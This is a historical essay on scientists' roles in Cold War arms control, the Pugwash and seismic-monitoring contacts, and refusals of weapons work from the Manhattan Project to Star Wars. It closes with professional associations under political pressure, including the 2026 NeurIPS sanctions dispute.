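Many American arms control experts thought a defence against nuclear missiles was dangerous, even though it would kill nobody and might save a city. They argued that an attacker could defeat it with fairly simple countermeasures, such as decoys. Trying to build one would still worry the other side, which would add missiles to be sure it could retaliate after an attack. An effective defence could make war more likely, because each country's ability to retaliate gave the other a reason not to strike first.

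Soviet scientists at Pugwash did not accept this reasoning at first, and Evangelista and colleagues say the Americans worked hard to persuade them. Jeremy Stone of the Federation of American Scientists went to Moscow five times in the late 1960s to make the case, according to *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers* in Physics Today. In May 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which strictly limited both sides' missile defences.

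Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist at Cornell University, searched Moscow's archives for evidence of the scientists' influence. He said in an interview, summarised in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994* (1994), that the archives held less than one might hope. One of his most valuable finds was a September 1972 report on what Pugwash had achieved in 15 years. Its author, Mikhail Millionshchikov, headed the Soviet Pugwash group and wanted the government to keep supporting it, so he had good reason to present its results favourably.

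*The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) explains how such an argument could spread from one country to another. Since nobody had fought a war between two nuclear powers, leaders had to base their expectations on theories and models, which an epistemic community of American experts supplied. The community consisted of several factions that shared some ground against common rivals, so its members did not have to agree on everything. Politicians selected some of the experts' ideas, which spread to other governments. Adler thus gives experts a large role in shaping the options governments can imagine, but a smaller role in the choice among them.

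In this account, private contact was only one of several channels. The American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, made the same case to the Soviet premier at a summit in June 1967, and the premier rejected it. Stone and his colleagues may have later succeeded where McNamara failed because Soviet scientists could explain the argument to their government themselves. But the United States also announced in September 1967 that it would build a missile defence, which gave the Soviet government a reason to reconsider that was independent of the physicists' efforts.

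Scholars who explain treaties by state interests point to parity and cost. By 1972 the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in the number of long-range missiles, so a treaty would not lock it into inferiority, and neither country wanted to pay for a defence that might not work. However, a Soviet general whom Zilinskas cites recalled that the General Staff thought the United States was still well ahead in the quality of its missiles and in fitting several warheads to each. That view also favoured a treaty, since a country that expects to lose a race in missile defence has good reason to ban such defences. State interests can therefore explain most of the agreement. The scientists probably contributed by helping Soviet officials see a limit on defences as a gain for Soviet security.

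### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

On 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped all Soviet nuclear tests. President Reagan refused to join the moratorium, saying that the United States could not verify it. At a conference in Copenhagen that autumn, Evgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, suggested that scientists could build their own laboratory to detect nuclear explosions, saying they did "not need anyone's permission to make it."

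At a Moscow workshop in May 1986, Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, proposed that the Council and the Soviet Academy of Sciences jointly run seismic stations around each country's main nuclear test site. Velikhov needed a good deal of permission from his government, which he sought over a weekend before signing an agreement. The Natural Resources Defense Council's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) dates the agreement to 28 May and gives its purpose as showing that verification was no obstacle to a test ban.

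The American seismologists reached Kazakhstan on 9 July and began setting up three stations around the Semipalatinsk test site. They placed the permanent instruments in boreholes 100 metres deep, away from surface noise, and recorded higher frequencies than earthquake researchers normally used. At those frequencies even a small nuclear explosion stands out as a sharp spike. The two teams later set off chemical explosions to measure how well the rock under the test sites carried seismic waves.

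Also on 9 July, the party's Central Committee formally approved the project. Its *CPSU CC Resolution* (1986) put Velikhov in charge of the Soviet side and told the propaganda department to arrange an interview with him in Pravda and television coverage of a station. An American quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *UC San Diego Seismologists* had correctly suspected in June that the Soviets had more than scientific reasons for agreeing, but he still expected to do valuable experiments.

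The Soviet military strongly opposed the project. *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) reports, based on Kremlin documents, that Velikhov and Cochran satisfied the military by agreeing to switch off the monitors if Soviet testing resumed. The stations could therefore never record a Soviet test. But they could show that Americans were able to work near a secret Soviet site and that the monitoring techniques were sound, which weakened Reagan's objection.

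The political results were mixed. Gorbachev was under pressure in the spring of 1986 to resume testing, but he extended the moratorium to the end of the year, and the project gave him an argument for doing so. In August the US House of Representatives voted to stop all American tests above one kiloton as long as the Soviets did the same. Von Hippel and colleagues write that the Soviet display of openness dramatically affected that vote. But the Soviets resumed testing in early 1987, and the US Senate did not agree to a halt until 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

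American officials were also slow to allow a return visit. In July 1986 Cochran expected Soviet scientists in Nevada by November, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site*, but they did not arrive until 1988. That year, after the private project had shown that such visits were possible, the two governments measured each other's test explosions in the Joint Verification Experiment. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites the experiment as a model for work between rivals on AI safety.

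### Access to leaders

Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that what such contacts could achieve depended on each country's political structure. In the Soviet Union, very few people could reach the leader, but a leader they persuaded could act quickly. In the United States, scientists could approach many members of Congress and officials, but many of them could also block a policy. Velikhov's weekend and the Senate's six years fit this pattern closely.

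Velikhov had unusual access because he had accompanied Gorbachev to Britain in December 1984 and then become a close adviser, but he could not always get what he wanted. In February 1987 he proposed inviting Americans to Sary Shagan, a test range where the Pentagon said the Soviets had lasers that could attack satellites. The Central Committee refused within a week, after its staff warned that visitors would see how old the equipment was. Velikhov took Americans there anyway in July 1989, and they found lasers no more powerful than those used in industry.

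His other tours helped produce real restraint. In September 1987 he took members of Congress to a radar station near Krasnoyarsk that Washington said violated the ABM Treaty. A Soviet official had privately admitted the violation nine months earlier. The Soviet government publicly admitted it in 1989 and began to demolish the station, although American diplomats had also been demanding this for years.

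Velikhov's greatest influence may have been on the Soviet decision not to build missile defences in space. Reagan had announced such a plan, the Strategic Defense Initiative, in 1983. Many American scientists opposed it, and some pledged not to work on it. Some Soviet weapons designers wanted a similar programme, but Velikhov advised Gorbachev in 1985 not to copy the American plan, according to Physics Today's *How Gorbachev and Velikhov slowed the nuclear arms race* (2009). Soviet scientists recommended much cheaper countermeasures instead. Years of discussion with senior American physicists had partly shaped their views, though Velikhov also knew the limits of high-powered lasers from his own research.

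Many people in the United States credit Reagan, saying that his military spending forced a bankrupt Soviet Union to give up. Abrams (2001), in a review of *Unarmed Forces*, dismisses this as conservative mythology and thinks Evangelista makes a strong case for the scientists. But cost and scientific advice are hard to separate, because scientists told Gorbachev what a missile defence would cost and whether it would work. American pressure forced him to choose a response, and the scientists' advice made it easier to choose a cheap one. Governments could also cooperate without prompting from outside scientists. Bucknall and colleagues note that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

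The party's approval of its scientists allowed the Soviet state to use Velikhov for propaganda, but it also meant that generals and ministers had to take him seriously. A dissident with the same ideas could not have brought American instruments to Semipalatinsk. Contact therefore depended on finding Soviet scientists who favoured restraint and had the party's trust.

### The biological weapons programme

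Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist, had similar access to an earlier Soviet leader and used it for the opposite purpose. He became a full member of the Academy in 1970 and soon became one of the Politburo's two scientific advisers. Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West, and he wanted money for the new methods of genetic engineering. According to Zilinskas, he concluded that the quickest way to get it was to promise weapons. He reportedly said that the Central Committee would pay nothing for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support".

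In 1970 or early 1971 Ovchinnikov reportedly wrote to the Central Committee that the new biology was vital to national defence. The story comes from Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist who heard about the letter from friends in the Academy and later defected. The official records remain secret, so historians have relied heavily on defectors and interviews. Several former weapons scientists told Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in biological weapons and saw them as a way to gain power and funds.

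In July 1969 Britain proposed a treaty against biological weapons that would have banned research and allowed inspections to detect cheating. The United States gave up its offensive programme that November. The Soviet Union opposed the treaty until 1971, when it began to negotiate the final text with the United States. The two governments removed the research ban and the inspections, and signed the convention in April 1972. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) recounts that the Central Committee had approved a huge expansion of the Soviet programme a few months before the signing. When the Soviet Union ratified the convention in 1975, it declared that it had no biological weapons, according to slides from the University of Maryland (2013).

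The programme grew to between 40 and 50 facilities, and its reserve factories could have begun making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of being ordered to. Leitenberg names a small group of senior Academy scientists among those chiefly responsible for keeping the programme going. Zilinskas gives more weight to the military, because the General Staff had the final say on new weapons, but agrees that Ovchinnikov's influence was vital.

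The national-defence exception helped to keep lower-ranking scientists at work. Officers of the KGB, the security service, told them that the United States was secretly continuing its own programme, though some thought this a crude appeal to patriotism. American agencies had encouraged this belief by using a double agent to feed Moscow false reports of a continuing programme until 1971, but Leitenberg doubts that the reports affected the Soviet decision. American openness did little to correct the impression. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister visited a former American weapons laboratory that was becoming a cancer research centre, and complained that the visit was superficial.

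Some of the Americans who favoured contact misjudged the evidence of Soviet treaty violations. In 1979 at least 68 people died of anthrax in the city of Sverdlovsk. Washington correctly suspected an accident at a military laboratory, while Moscow blamed contaminated meat. The Federation of American Scientists' *A New Approach to Compliance with the CBW Treaties* (1988) described the evidence of violations, including the American account of Sverdlovsk, as "largely discredited".

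The American and Soviet academies of sciences held private talks on biological weapons. In October 1989 an American delegation led by the geneticist Joshua Lederberg met Soviet colleagues at the Shemyakin Institute in Moscow to discuss how to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention. According to the confidential record by the National Academy of Sciences (1989), the discussion was serious and friendly. The Soviets proposed that each parliament appoint a committee with the right to inspect the other country. A Soviet colonel objected that the Americans' suggested limits on dangerous agents would allow 500 tons of anthrax. The Americans also toured the institute and admired its world-class equipment.

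Ovchinnikov had directed the institute. In an interview that Zilinskas quotes, a later director said it was one of five Academy institutes chosen to carry out secret decrees on what he called biosecurity. Zilinskas identifies this work as part of the weapons programme. It is unclear how much each Soviet delegate knew, but the Americans had discussed how to detect forbidden research inside an institute that had taken part in the programme.

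Pasechnik's defection to Britain in 1989 gave Western governments the detailed evidence that these talks had not provided. American and British leaders and diplomats then pressed the Soviet government as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991 to close the programme. Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it. He had admitted American seismologists to Semipalatinsk, so access to a reformer was not enough to get the programme closed. His military lied to him about the programme, and by then he was too weak politically to confront the military.

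Nuclear tests are also much easier to monitor than work on biological weapons. An explosion shakes the ground in other countries, whereas a laboratory that grows anthrax for weapons can look like one that makes vaccines. Scientists at Semipalatinsk could give their governments measurements as well as assurances, but those who met at the Shemyakin Institute had only assurances. In 1992, after the Soviet collapse, Russia's president Boris Yeltsin admitted that the biological weapons programme had existed and promised to end it, but in 2014 Russia's three main military laboratories for biological weapons were still closed to outsiders.

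## Scientists who refused weapons work

Joseph Rotblat worked on the atomic bomb and left the project before he ran the Pugwash conferences. Refusal can in principle do more than a private meeting, because a state that cannot get the work done has to stop or wait, but states have usually managed without the scientists who refused. The hydrogen bomb is the only case below in which scientists' reluctance may have significantly delayed the work.

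### Leaving the Manhattan Project

Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the British team at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, in January 1944. He said in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* that he took part only because he feared a German bomb. That March, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, remarked over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then American allies. By the end of the year it was clear that Germany had abandoned its bomb effort, and Rotblat asked to leave.

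The laboratory's intelligence chief responded with a thick file accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat recalled in *Rotblat Account* that the chief soon conceded the file was worthless but forbade him to tell anyone his real reason for leaving. The project went on as before after Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. He lost a box containing all his research notes on the way and spent the rest of his career in medical physics.

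Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds, according to Holdren in *Retrospective*. Rotblat thought that most of his colleagues were content to let others decide how to use their work. Those with scruples most often told him they stayed because they were curious to see whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. The national-defence exception had brought many of these scientists into weapons work, but only Rotblat treated the end of the German threat as a reason to stop.

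In June 1945 seven scientists still working at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before using it on Japan. They warned in *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for international control of nuclear weapons and start an arms race. They thought other countries might need only three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later. Army censors inked out parts of the report.

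In early July 1945 Leo Szilard drafted a petition asking President Truman not to use atomic bombs at that stage of the war. *Leo Szilard’s Petition to the President* records that it gathered 59 signatures in Chicago. He then rewrote it to attract more support. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), accepted that the bomb might be used if Japan rejected surrender terms that had been published in detail. This much weaker demand drew 70 signatures, only eleven more than the first version. Neither Truman nor the secretary of war saw the petition before the bombing of Hiroshima, according to the museum's introduction to the *Szilard Petition*. Officials later sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important", perhaps to retaliate against them.

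The scientists who signed the petition did not threaten to stop work. Such a threat would have come too late, because the Army had tested the bomb the day before.

### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

The first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, led some American officials and physicists to demand a hydrogen bomb, which would be up to a thousand times as powerful as existing bombs. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency responsible for nuclear weapons, consulted its nine scientific advisers, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos during the war. Eight of them met that October, and all eight opposed an all-out effort. The ninth, Glenn Seaborg, was abroad and had written that he could not conclude that the country should hold back.

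The General Advisory Committee (1949) thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years. Six members, including Oppenheimer, wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally because it might become "a weapon of genocide". They argued that if the Soviets built one anyway, America's atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, proposed inviting other nations to join a pledge not to build it, and thought existing instruments would probably detect a violator's test. None of the eight was refusing weapons work in general, and their report also called for more atomic bombs, including some for use on the battlefield.

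Truman decided to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb on 31 January 1950, after a seven-minute meeting. Three of the five atomic energy commissioners had originally opposed the weapon, but by then only the chairman, David Lilienthal, was still clearly against it. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) calls the decision virtually inevitable, given Truman's own inclinations and pressure from Congress and the military.

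The advice had failed, but the government still needed physicists, and several of the best declined to work on the weapon. Hans Bethe, who had led theoretical work at Los Alamos during the war, told the laboratory's director that developing it was morally wrong and unwise, though he might reconsider if war broke out. Julian Schwinger would not come "as things stand now", and Richard Feynman was "pretty definitely 'no'". Recruiters complained that Oppenheimer's lack of enthusiasm discouraged others.

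After war broke out in Korea that June, Bethe and other holdouts reluctantly agreed to consult on the project, though Bethe still hoped that the bomb would prove impossible. In early 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a design that looked practical, and Bethe joined the effort because the Soviets might now find it too. Feynman kept refusing, even after John Wheeler, his former teacher, wrote to him that March that there was at least a 40% chance of war by September. Wheeler had set up a second group at Princeton because so few theorists would move to Los Alamos.

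In 1954 a government security board found that opposition by Oppenheimer and others "did delay the initiation of concerted effort" on the hydrogen bomb, as Time's *The Atom* reported. The finding has some merit, because Wheeler was dismayed by how few theorists were working on the bomb. But the main obstacle in 1950 was that the design didn't work. Calculations by Ulam and Fermi, who was now helping despite his earlier opposition, showed that the fuel would probably stop burning. More theorists might have found a working design sooner, though probably by months rather than years. The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in November 1952, well within the five years the advisers had allowed.

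The scientists had more effect on public opinion. In the weeks after Truman's announcement, twelve prominent physicists called for a pledge not to use the weapon first, and Bethe, Oppenheimer and Albert Einstein made the case on national television. Between the end of January and March, the share of Americans who wanted to seek international control before going ahead with the weapon rose from about 45% to 68%, although most expected the attempt to fail. On 10 March Truman secretly ordered preparations for mass production. News that the physicist Klaus Fuchs had spied for the Soviet Union had just made the race seem more urgent to officials.

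Herbert York, a physicist who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb, examined whether following the advice would have been dangerous in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*. The Soviets had started their own high-priority programme at about the same time as the Americans. York assumed that they would have continued regardless, but without the American test to show them that a better design existed. He thought they would probably have succeeded in 1957 or 1958 instead of 1955. Even in his worst case, the United States would have caught up within months and had plenty of atomic bombs in the meantime. He put the chance that the delay would have led to an agreement at much less than even, but thought that chance was worth the small risk. York's estimates are informed guesses, and they depend heavily on how much the Soviets learned from the American test.

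Oppenheimer suffered more for his advice than Feynman did for his refusal. Scientists who wanted the bomb urged Truman not to reappoint him, and his term on the committee ended in 1952. The government suspended his security clearance in December 1953 and revoked it the following June. The Atomic Energy Commission (1954) cited his character and his communist associations. It said that neither it nor the security board had attached importance to his opinions in the 1949 debate, which is hard to reconcile with the board's finding about delay. Any government adviser could see that opposing a weapon might lead to an investigation of old friendships.

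### The Göttingen Eighteen

In April 1957 the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, publicly played down the danger of tactical nuclear weapons, which his government wanted for its new army. German nuclear physicists had already tried privately to change the defence minister's mind, without success. A week after Adenauer's remarks, eighteen of them, including Otto Hahn, Werner Heisenberg and Max Born, published a declaration written mainly by Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker. The University of Göttingen describes it as a rejection of Adenauer's account of the weapons.

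In the *Göttingen Declaration*, Bopp, Born and colleagues (1957) said that none of them would take part in making, testing or using atomic weapons. They also said a small country like Germany would be safest if it voluntarily gave up such weapons. They made no proposals to the great powers, and their refusal did not depend on what the Soviet Union did.

Adenauer was furious, but the signatories kept their positions. They had little work to withhold, because West Germany had promised its allies in 1954 not to manufacture nuclear weapons, and the United States would make any warheads for the West German army and keep them in its custody. The declaration helped start a large public campaign against nuclear arms. Adenauer's party still won an outright majority that September, and the following March parliament voted to equip the army with weapons that could carry nuclear warheads. West Germany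 never built a bomb, but its alliance commitments explain this better than the physicists' refusal does.

In a dissertation on the Eighteen, Lorenz stresses that they acted together although their motives differed, and calls them "a blocked elite", experts without representation in government. That suggests the declaration was partly a bid for political influence.

### The pledge against Star Wars money

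Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, which critics nicknamed "Star Wars", had a proposed research budget of \$26 billion over five years. In spring 1985 the programme's managers invited universities to take part and received about 3,000 inquiries, which they advertised as an overwhelming response. That June Lisbeth Gronlund and David Wright at Cornell began circulating a pledge "neither to solicit nor accept" the programme's money. Organisers soon combined the pledge with a similar one from the University of Illinois.

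The signatories did not want taking the money to count as an endorsement. David Mermin, a Cornell physicist, told Physics Today that every grant application would signal to Congress that scientists supported the plan, whatever disclaimers came with it. In the text reproduced by the American Physical Society (APS), the signatories said they hoped their refusal would persuade the public and Congress.

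By 13 May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed the pledge to refuse "Star Wars" research, according to Physics Today. That September, Optics News (now OPN) put the total at more than 6,500, including 57% of the professors in the country's top 20 physics departments. At Illinois, 53 of the 73 physicists had signed by autumn 1985. NZPA-Reuter's *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'* reported that 75% of Princeton's physics faculty had signed. A rival committee supporting the programme had about 90 members.

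The signatories gave up possible grants, which was a small sacrifice for a tenured theorist and a larger one for a young experimentalist. But the programme needed other people more than it needed physics professors. The head of electrical engineering at Cornell estimated that between a fifth and a quarter of that faculty had shown some interest in contracts, Physics Today reported. Weapons laboratories and defence companies did most of the work. The Scientist's *So They Say* mentions the resignation of Peter Hagelstein, who had designed the X-ray laser that helped to inspire the programme. His laboratory continued with the laser even after he left.

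Congress regularly gave the programme less than Reagan requested, though its budget still grew to more than \$3 billion a year. The pledge let sceptical legislators argue that most leading physicists would not work on the plan. But many of them already objected that it cost too much and threatened the 1972 missile defence treaty, so it's hard to say how much difference the pledge made.

Some critics of the programme also disliked the pledge. Jack Ruina, an engineer who shared their doubts about missile defence, warned in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom* against restraining university research and putting pressure on colleagues. A professor could freely refuse the money, but a graduate student might find it awkward to accept it when most of the department had signed the pledge.

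### David Parnas and the software argument

David Parnas, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, had advised the American military for more than a decade when the missile defence office recruited him in May 1985. The New York Times' *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (1985) reported that he was one of nine members of a panel on the computers that would run a battle, and that the pay was \$1,000 a day. He resigned on 28 June because he thought nobody could ever trust the software, though he did not object to military work as such. He gave his reasons in eight short essays, published together in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*.

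The software would have to spot missiles, distinguish warheads from decoys, aim weapons and check for hits, all within minutes. Parnas first explained why large programs are unreliable. An engineer who tests a bridge under two loads can be fairly confident about the loads in between, because the bridge's behaviour changes gradually. A program can be in an enormous number of states, and one small error can change its behaviour completely, so a successful test is little evidence that the program will handle the next case.

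Programmers usually make large systems dependable by correcting the failures that appear when people use them. A missile defence system could not improve this way, because its first real use would be in a nuclear war. Nobody could stage a realistic test, and there would be no time to fix mistakes during the battle. The designers would also have to guess what Soviet missiles and decoys would look like, and the Soviets could change them. The fighting might also destroy parts of the computer network.

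Parnas then considered whether mathematical proofs or artificial intelligence could help. A proof can show that a program meets its specification, but nobody knew enough about a future attack to write a complete specification. He thought the artificial intelligence of the time would make matters worse, because its programs followed rules of thumb that developers had adjusted by trial and error, which made their behaviour hard to predict.

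Other panel members thought he had given up too soon, since their job was to find problems and try to solve them. The Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel* called his the first known resignation by a scientist hired by the missile defence office. The panel continued without him as the Eastport Study Group (1986) and concluded that the necessary software was achievable. But it also recommended a looser design whose parts would depend less on central coordination and be easier to test. Parnas may have influenced that recommendation, though he remained unconvinced.

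His resignation had a much greater effect on the public argument, because newspapers quoted the essays widely and other computer scientists had to answer them. That October, he debated panel members at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Bowyer (2002) later built a teaching module on the controversy for computing students.

Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility was one of the debate's sponsors. It began in October 1981 as a discussion group on an electronic message system at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, according to Stanford University Libraries' *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, Records, 1980-2007*. Its founders feared nuclear war, and they soon challenged the Strategic Computing Initiative, a Pentagon programme to develop AI for military uses. *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) describes how early members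 studied military planning documents and criticised them on technical grounds.

The group did more to share its members' expertise than to organise refusals of military work. Members could explain to journalists and legislators why a system might fail, but they had no power over who took the contracts. The group was the earliest organised opposition to military AI in the United States, but it did not stop the Strategic Computing Initiative, the programme it was founded to question, which ran for about a decade. It later turned to privacy and other subjects, and dissolved in 2013.

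A government can answer a moral objection by pointing to a threat, as happened with Bethe and the Korean War, but a threat does not make unreliable software work. This gave Parnas's argument one advantage over Bethe's. Warnings that nobody could control a superintelligent system have the same advantage. However, a government can find other experts who disagree with a technical objection, and a technical advance can remove it.

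### Substitutes, divided governments and rivals

| Case | Could others do the work? | Was the elected government divided? | Did anyone on the rival side refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1944–45 | Yes | No; few elected politicians knew about it | No known refusal affected the outcome |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–51 | Partly; top theorists were scarce | Officials were, but most had fallen into line by January 1950 | No organised refusal |
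| Göttingen, 1957 | Yes, in the United States | Yes; the main opposition party was against nuclear arms | No |
| Missile defence, 1985–86 | Mostly | Yes, in Congress | No, but Soviet scientists advised against copying the plan |

Most of these results depended on whether the government could replace the scientists who refused. Refusal had some effect on the hydrogen bomb because the project needed a new idea, and only a few people were likely to have it. Once Teller and Ulam found it, the remaining work needed many competent people instead of a few exceptional ones, and the government could hire them. Refusal by leading AI researchers would therefore matter most before a breakthrough, but that is also when it is hardest to know which work to withhold.

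Political division mattered more for persuasion. Congress was already arguing over the budget when the missile defence pledge appeared, so legislators could use the pledge in that debate. In 1950 the physicists won over much of the public, but Congress was pressing for the bomb and Truman made the important decisions in secret. The Göttingen physicists had the opposition party's support but still lost, because Adenauer had a majority.

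None of these refusals had a counterpart in the rival country. Pyotr Kapitsa, a leading Soviet physicist, withdrew from the Soviet atomic project at the end of 1945 and later lost his institute. But he objected mainly to how Lavrenty Beria, the former secret police chief, was running the project, and it continued without him. *Harvard Physicists Endorse Anti Nuke Political Statement* (1983) reports that more than 100 Harvard physicists and scientists from 43 countries, including the Soviet Union, signed a petition that year to halt the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. The signers were making a joint demand on governments rather than jointly refusing to work on weapons.

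Scientists came closest to mutual restraint over missile defence. American physicists declined funding for it while Velikhov and his colleagues advised Gorbachev against a similar system, but neither group made its action conditional on the other's.

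## Professional bodies under nationalist pressure

Associations, journals and conferences have more power than most individual scientists to keep researchers in rival countries in touch, because they last for decades and decide who can publish, review papers and attend meetings. But each has to obey the law of the country where it is registered, and many want its government's money or support. Pressure can also come from their own members, as it did after 1918, when the Allied academies shut German scientists out with little prompting from their governments.

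### Three associations that gave way

Franz Boas, a German-born professor at Columbia University, was probably the most influential anthropologist in the United States when he wrote to The Nation in December 1919. He accused four anthropologists, without naming them, of spying for the American government during the war while claiming to do research in Central America. He thought they had betrayed science and given foreigners a reason to distrust every visiting researcher. Ten days after the letter appeared, the council of the American Anthropological Association voted 20 to 10 to censure him. Boas lost his seat on the council, while the accused men, three of whom had voted for the censure, went unpunished. The council had motives besides patriotism, since Boas and his students had long been at odds with anthropologists in Washington and at Harvard. The association repudiated the censure in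 2005.

The Nazi dictatorship dismissed Jewish professors after 1933, and many emigrated. The German Physical Society did not protest, but it let them remain members and showed some independence. Its chairman, Max von Laue, publicly compared the attacks on Einstein's theory of relativity to the Church's persecution of Galileo, and the society kept Johannes Stark, a Nazi supporter, from succeeding him. In December 1938, a month after the November pogrom, a later chairman, Peter Debye, wrote to members that Jews in Germany could no longer belong and asked them to resign. The society held out longer than many German associations, but this did little for people who had already lost their jobs. The exclusion ended only with the Nazi regime, and the society did not commission historians to examine its record until the 2000s.

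In 2005, while critics were accusing the military of torturing prisoners at Guantánamo Bay, a task force of the American Psychological Association (APA) concluded that psychologists could ethically assist in national-security interrogations. Six of the nine voting members had ties to the military or the intelligence agencies, and the APA's board approved the report within days. In 2008 the membership voted to keep psychologists out of detention sites that broke international law, but the association did not make the ban enforceable. In July 2015 David Hoffman, a former prosecutor hired by the APA to investigate, reported that its officials had worked with the Pentagon to keep the ethics guidance loose. He thought they mainly wanted to please an important employer of psychologists. Several of the people he criticised denied this and sued. In August 2015 the APA's council voted 157 to 1 to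 bar members from national-security interrogations.

No law required either American association to act as it did. Most members of each lived under one government, and the people the associations harmed or abandoned had no way to retaliate. Detainees at Guantánamo, for example, did no work for the APA that they could withhold. Chinese computer scientists have more leverage because they write and review a large share of the papers on which American computing associations depend.

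### Huawei and the IEEE's reviewers

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, on its Entity List. American organisations then needed a licence to send Huawei any goods, software or technical information that the export rules covered. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a New York association that publishes many of the main journals in computing, worried that sending a manuscript to a Huawei engineer for peer review might count as an export, because reviewers see technical information that is not yet public.

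At the end of May the IEEE told its editors to stop using Huawei staff as reviewers or editors. Huawei employees could still be members, submit papers and attend conferences. When the instructions leaked, the China Computer Federation, the country's main association of computer scientists, suspended cooperation with the IEEE's communications society. Zhang Haixia, a professor at Peking University, resigned from the boards of IEEE journals. The IEEE lifted the restriction on 2 June, saying the Commerce Department had clarified how the rules applied to publishing.

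The export rules do not cover published information or fundamental research, whose results scientists ordinarily share. They also treat a manuscript as published once its author sends it to a journal's editors and reviewers, intending it to become public if accepted. So a Huawei engineer who reviewed a manuscript received nothing the rules restricted. The protests probably made the IEEE act faster, but it could back down safely because its own government had told it that the bar on Huawei reviewers was unnecessary.

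### How sanctions law reaches a journal

The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) enforces a separate body of law, economic sanctions, which can forbid Americans to provide a service to a listed person or institution even if no technology changes hands. OFAC once treated editing as such a service and ruled that journals needed the government's permission to edit papers from countries under embargo. It reversed the ruling in 2004, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026), so IEEE journals could continue reviewing and copy-editing papers from Iran, Iraq, Cuba, Libya and Sudan.

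The central issue in the 2026 dispute was the difference between two Treasury lists. Some news reports added to the confusion by referring to the Commerce Department's Entity List.

| List | Department | What it restricts | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Commerce | Exports of goods, software and technology without a licence | Huawei |
| Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) list | Treasury | Almost all dealings, including services | Militant groups, drug traffickers |
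| Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies list | Treasury | Trading in the companies' securities | Huawei, the chipmaker SMIC |

OFAC's public search tool covers both Treasury lists, so a search for Huawei produces a match. But the match means only that Americans may not trade Huawei's securities. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), an unsigned analysis, points out that this restriction has nothing to do with reviewing papers.

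The law on SDN institutions is less clear. No court has decided whether peer review is a forbidden service, according to the same analysis. Sanctions law exempts "informational materials", but the exemption fits a finished article better than help improving a draft. In a 2024 settlement, OFAC accepted that people under sanctions could speak at certain public conferences, on conditions such as no payment and no technical help. Peer review goes further than letting someone speak, because editors recruit reviewers and authors get detailed advice. A cautious lawyer could therefore reasonably tell a conference to turn away papers from SDN institutions, but had no comparable reason to turn away papers from Huawei.

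### NeurIPS, 23 to 27 March 2026

A California-based foundation runs the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the three most prestigious meetings in machine learning. On 23 March 2026 the foundation published a handbook for that year's authors and reviewers, in which it said American law barred it from providing "services" to people representing sanctioned institutions. The foundation said these services included peer review, editing and publishing, so it was "unable to accept or publish submissions from these institutions". The handbook linked to the general search tool of the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC).

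Baptista reported for Reuters that earlier rules had excluded only institutions on the SDN list. Reuters also reported that the new wording appeared to exclude SMIC and Huawei, a past sponsor of the conference. The Wire China found dozens of Chinese organisations in the database, including the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk. One Chinese commentator put the number at more than 800.

In a statement reproduced by the newspaper Guangming Daily (詹, 2026), the China Computer Federation called on all Chinese computer scientists to refuse to work for NeurIPS in any capacity and to stop submitting papers to it. The federation demanded that all institutions have an equal right to submit. It said it would remove NeurIPS from its catalogue of recommended conferences if NeurIPS did not promptly correct its mistake. Chinese universities consult the catalogue when they decide on promotions.

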